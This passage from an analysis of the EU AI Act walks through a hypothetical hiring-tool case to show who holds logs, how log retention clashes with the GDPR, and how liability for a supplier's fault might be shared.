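- the type and origin of the training data.

Developers of free, open-source models don't have to provide this information unless the model poses a systemic risk. The list of required information omits logs, retention periods and numerical precision, all of which can depend on the host. Reed and colleagues point out that the information is generic. A developer can describe known biases in its training data, but it probably cannot predict how the risks differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

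### A hiring tool and its missing log

Suppose a small firm starts selling a tool in 2028 that scores job applications. The tool sends each application, along with the firm's system prompt, to a model that a larger company developed and a cloud host runs. A supermarket chain uses the scores to decide whom to interview. The small firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and the supermarket chain is its deployer. The model's developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, and the cloud host is a supplier to the small firm.

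| Log or document | Who should have it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model | Developer writes it; small firm receives it | Article 53 and Annex XII |
| Agreements on information, access and help | Small firm, with the developer and the host | Article 25 |
| Technical documentation of the tool | Small firm, for ten years | Articles 11 and 18 |
| Instructions, including how to collect and read the logs | Small firm writes them; supermarket receives them | Article 13 |
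| Tool's log of applications, prompt versions and scores | Small firm, for at least six months | Articles 12 and 19 |
| Tool's log on the supermarket's systems, with scores shown and recruiters' actions | Supermarket, for at least six months | Articles 12 and 26 |
| Log of the host's software version, settings and servers | Host, if it keeps one | Its agreement with the small firm |

In March, the host updates its inference software and introduces a fault that lowers the scores of 5% of applications. The supermarket receives 2,000 applications that month, so the fault affects about 100 people. In May, one of them, an experienced store manager, asks why the supermarket rejected her.

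The supermarket's log shows that she scored 31 and that a recruiter rejected everyone below 50. The supermarket refers her to the small firm for an explanation of the score. The small firm can show what it sent to the model and what came back, but it says the host has the records of the software and servers. The host deleted those records after 30 days and says it is neither the provider nor the deployer of a hiring tool.

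If control means possession, all three may have kept every log the Act required of them. But none can show that the fault caused the low score, or identify the other 99 applicants.

The small firm has the least excuse for not recording the software version, because Article 12 applies to its tool. If the host's software can change a score, its version is probably relevant to identifying risks, and the tool should record it. The firm could require the host to return a version number with every answer. The firm could also keep its own log for six months. The AI Office may publish template terms for these contracts, which could help small customers, but suppliers would not have to use them.

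The small firm might also be able to work out which applications the fault affected. If it had kept all 2,000 and could still use the same model, it could score them again after the host fixed the fault. If repeated scores normally differ by no more than five points, but about 100 applications now score at least 20 points higher, the fault probably affected those applications. To run this test, though, the firm would need to have kept 2,000 people's work histories, home addresses and reasons for leaving their last job.

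### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from keeping data that identifies people for longer than they need it. Fazlioglu (2026) writes in *EU AI Act* that the GDPR and the AI Act have "numerous points of overlap and, in some cases, even tension and inconsistency". Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR centres on people's rights over their data.

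The AI Act leaves the GDPR unchanged, and its six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise. But the GDPR allows organisations to process personal data when a legal duty makes this necessary, and it limits the right to erasure for the same reason. The most workable reading is that the Act justifies keeping the required logs for six months, but a company needs another reason to keep them longer or to store more than the logs require.

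Regulators have taken a similar approach to the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires online platforms to protect children. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts that this duty can justify processing personal data if the platform demonstrates that the processing is necessary and proportionate. The board adds that a platform should not permanently store a user's age on the basis of this duty alone.

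In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, confirmed that the EDPB and the Commission were writing joint guidelines on the AI Act. In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that a draft could come soon and that the regulators might adopt a final version by the end of the year.

In the meantime, the small firm could separate the log from the applications. The log might contain a random number for each applicant, the time, the score, the prompt and model versions, and a hash of the application. If the store manager complained, she could resend her application, and the firm could check it against the hash and score it again. The firm would keep very little personal data this way, but it would not help the other 99 people, who don't know that anything went wrong. To find them, the firm would have to keep the full applications,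 perhaps encrypted under a separate key that it destroys after six months.

A firm that processes job applications for an employer must normally delete or return them when the contract ends, unless the law requires it to store them. If the firm argued that a log was not under its control, it would also undermine its legal reason for keeping that log.

### Sharing liability or choosing one responsible party

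The AI Act sets duties and fines but does not specify who should compensate the store manager. Reed and colleagues propose allocating responsibility "according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity". The organisation that uses the AI system would still be primarily responsible, but regulators would also consider the responsibility of the companies that supplied it. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal would increase the responsibilities of suppliers like Microsoft.

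In the hiring example, the host introduced the fault and was best able to prevent it. The small firm chose the host and could have tested the tool after each update. The supermarket knew least about the software because the host was beyond its accountability horizon, but it let recruiters reject everyone who scored below 50. It seems unfair to make the supermarket bear the whole cost of a fault it could neither see nor fix.

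Apportioning responsibility is difficult in practice because a court would need evidence of what each company did. If the host's log is gone, nobody can prove the host's share. Responsibility based on knowledge can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Reed and colleagues observe that careful monitoring creates evidence against the company that does it, so regulated companies "will naturally prefer ignorance". If the supermarket found that the tool gave women lower scores, a record of this could support claims under the AI Act, the GDPR and equality law. The exception for logs outside a company's control adds to this incentive, since a company can avoid both the work and the evidence by leaving the logs with a supplier.

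A court could reduce the incentive by judging companies on what they should have recorded as well as what they knew. For example, it might presume that a fault lay with the company that could have kept the decisive log but chose not to.

Others want the law to identify a responsible party before anything goes wrong. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, describe a "legal attribution gap", in which an AI agent can prove it has technical permission to act but nobody can tell who is legally responsible for it. They propose registering each AI system to one or more identified people or organisations. A victim would then know whom to approach without tracing the system through several companies. Registration alone would not show what caused a fault, and if several parties were registered, the victim might still face a dispute between them.

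Existing decisions prevent organisations from blaming their software. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked people from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority said that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data-protection authority rejected that defence. Neither case determined how an organisation should share the cost with its suppliers.

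A stricter rule would make the organisation that deploys an AI agent liable even if it had taken reasonable care. Blycha and colleagues treat this as an open question. They warn that without good ways to manage and insure the risk, such liability could deter organisations from using agents at all.

The two approaches could work together. The store manager could claim the full amount from the supermarket, the only company she dealt with, and the supermarket could recover a share from the small firm and the host. She would not have to investigate an inference server, and the supermarket would have a reason to ask about logs before buying the tool. The arrangement would work less well if the employer were small and could not afford to sue its suppliers, or if the firm that sold the tool had gone out of business.

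A rule like those in financial regulation could secure the evidence in advance. UK rules require financial firms that outsource work to ensure that their suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and give access to relevant data and premises. According to Reed and colleagues, these rules encouraged suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms. A similar rule for high-risk AI could require the supermarket to secure access to the host's log through the small firm. The host could still store the log, but deleting it after 30 days would break a contract.
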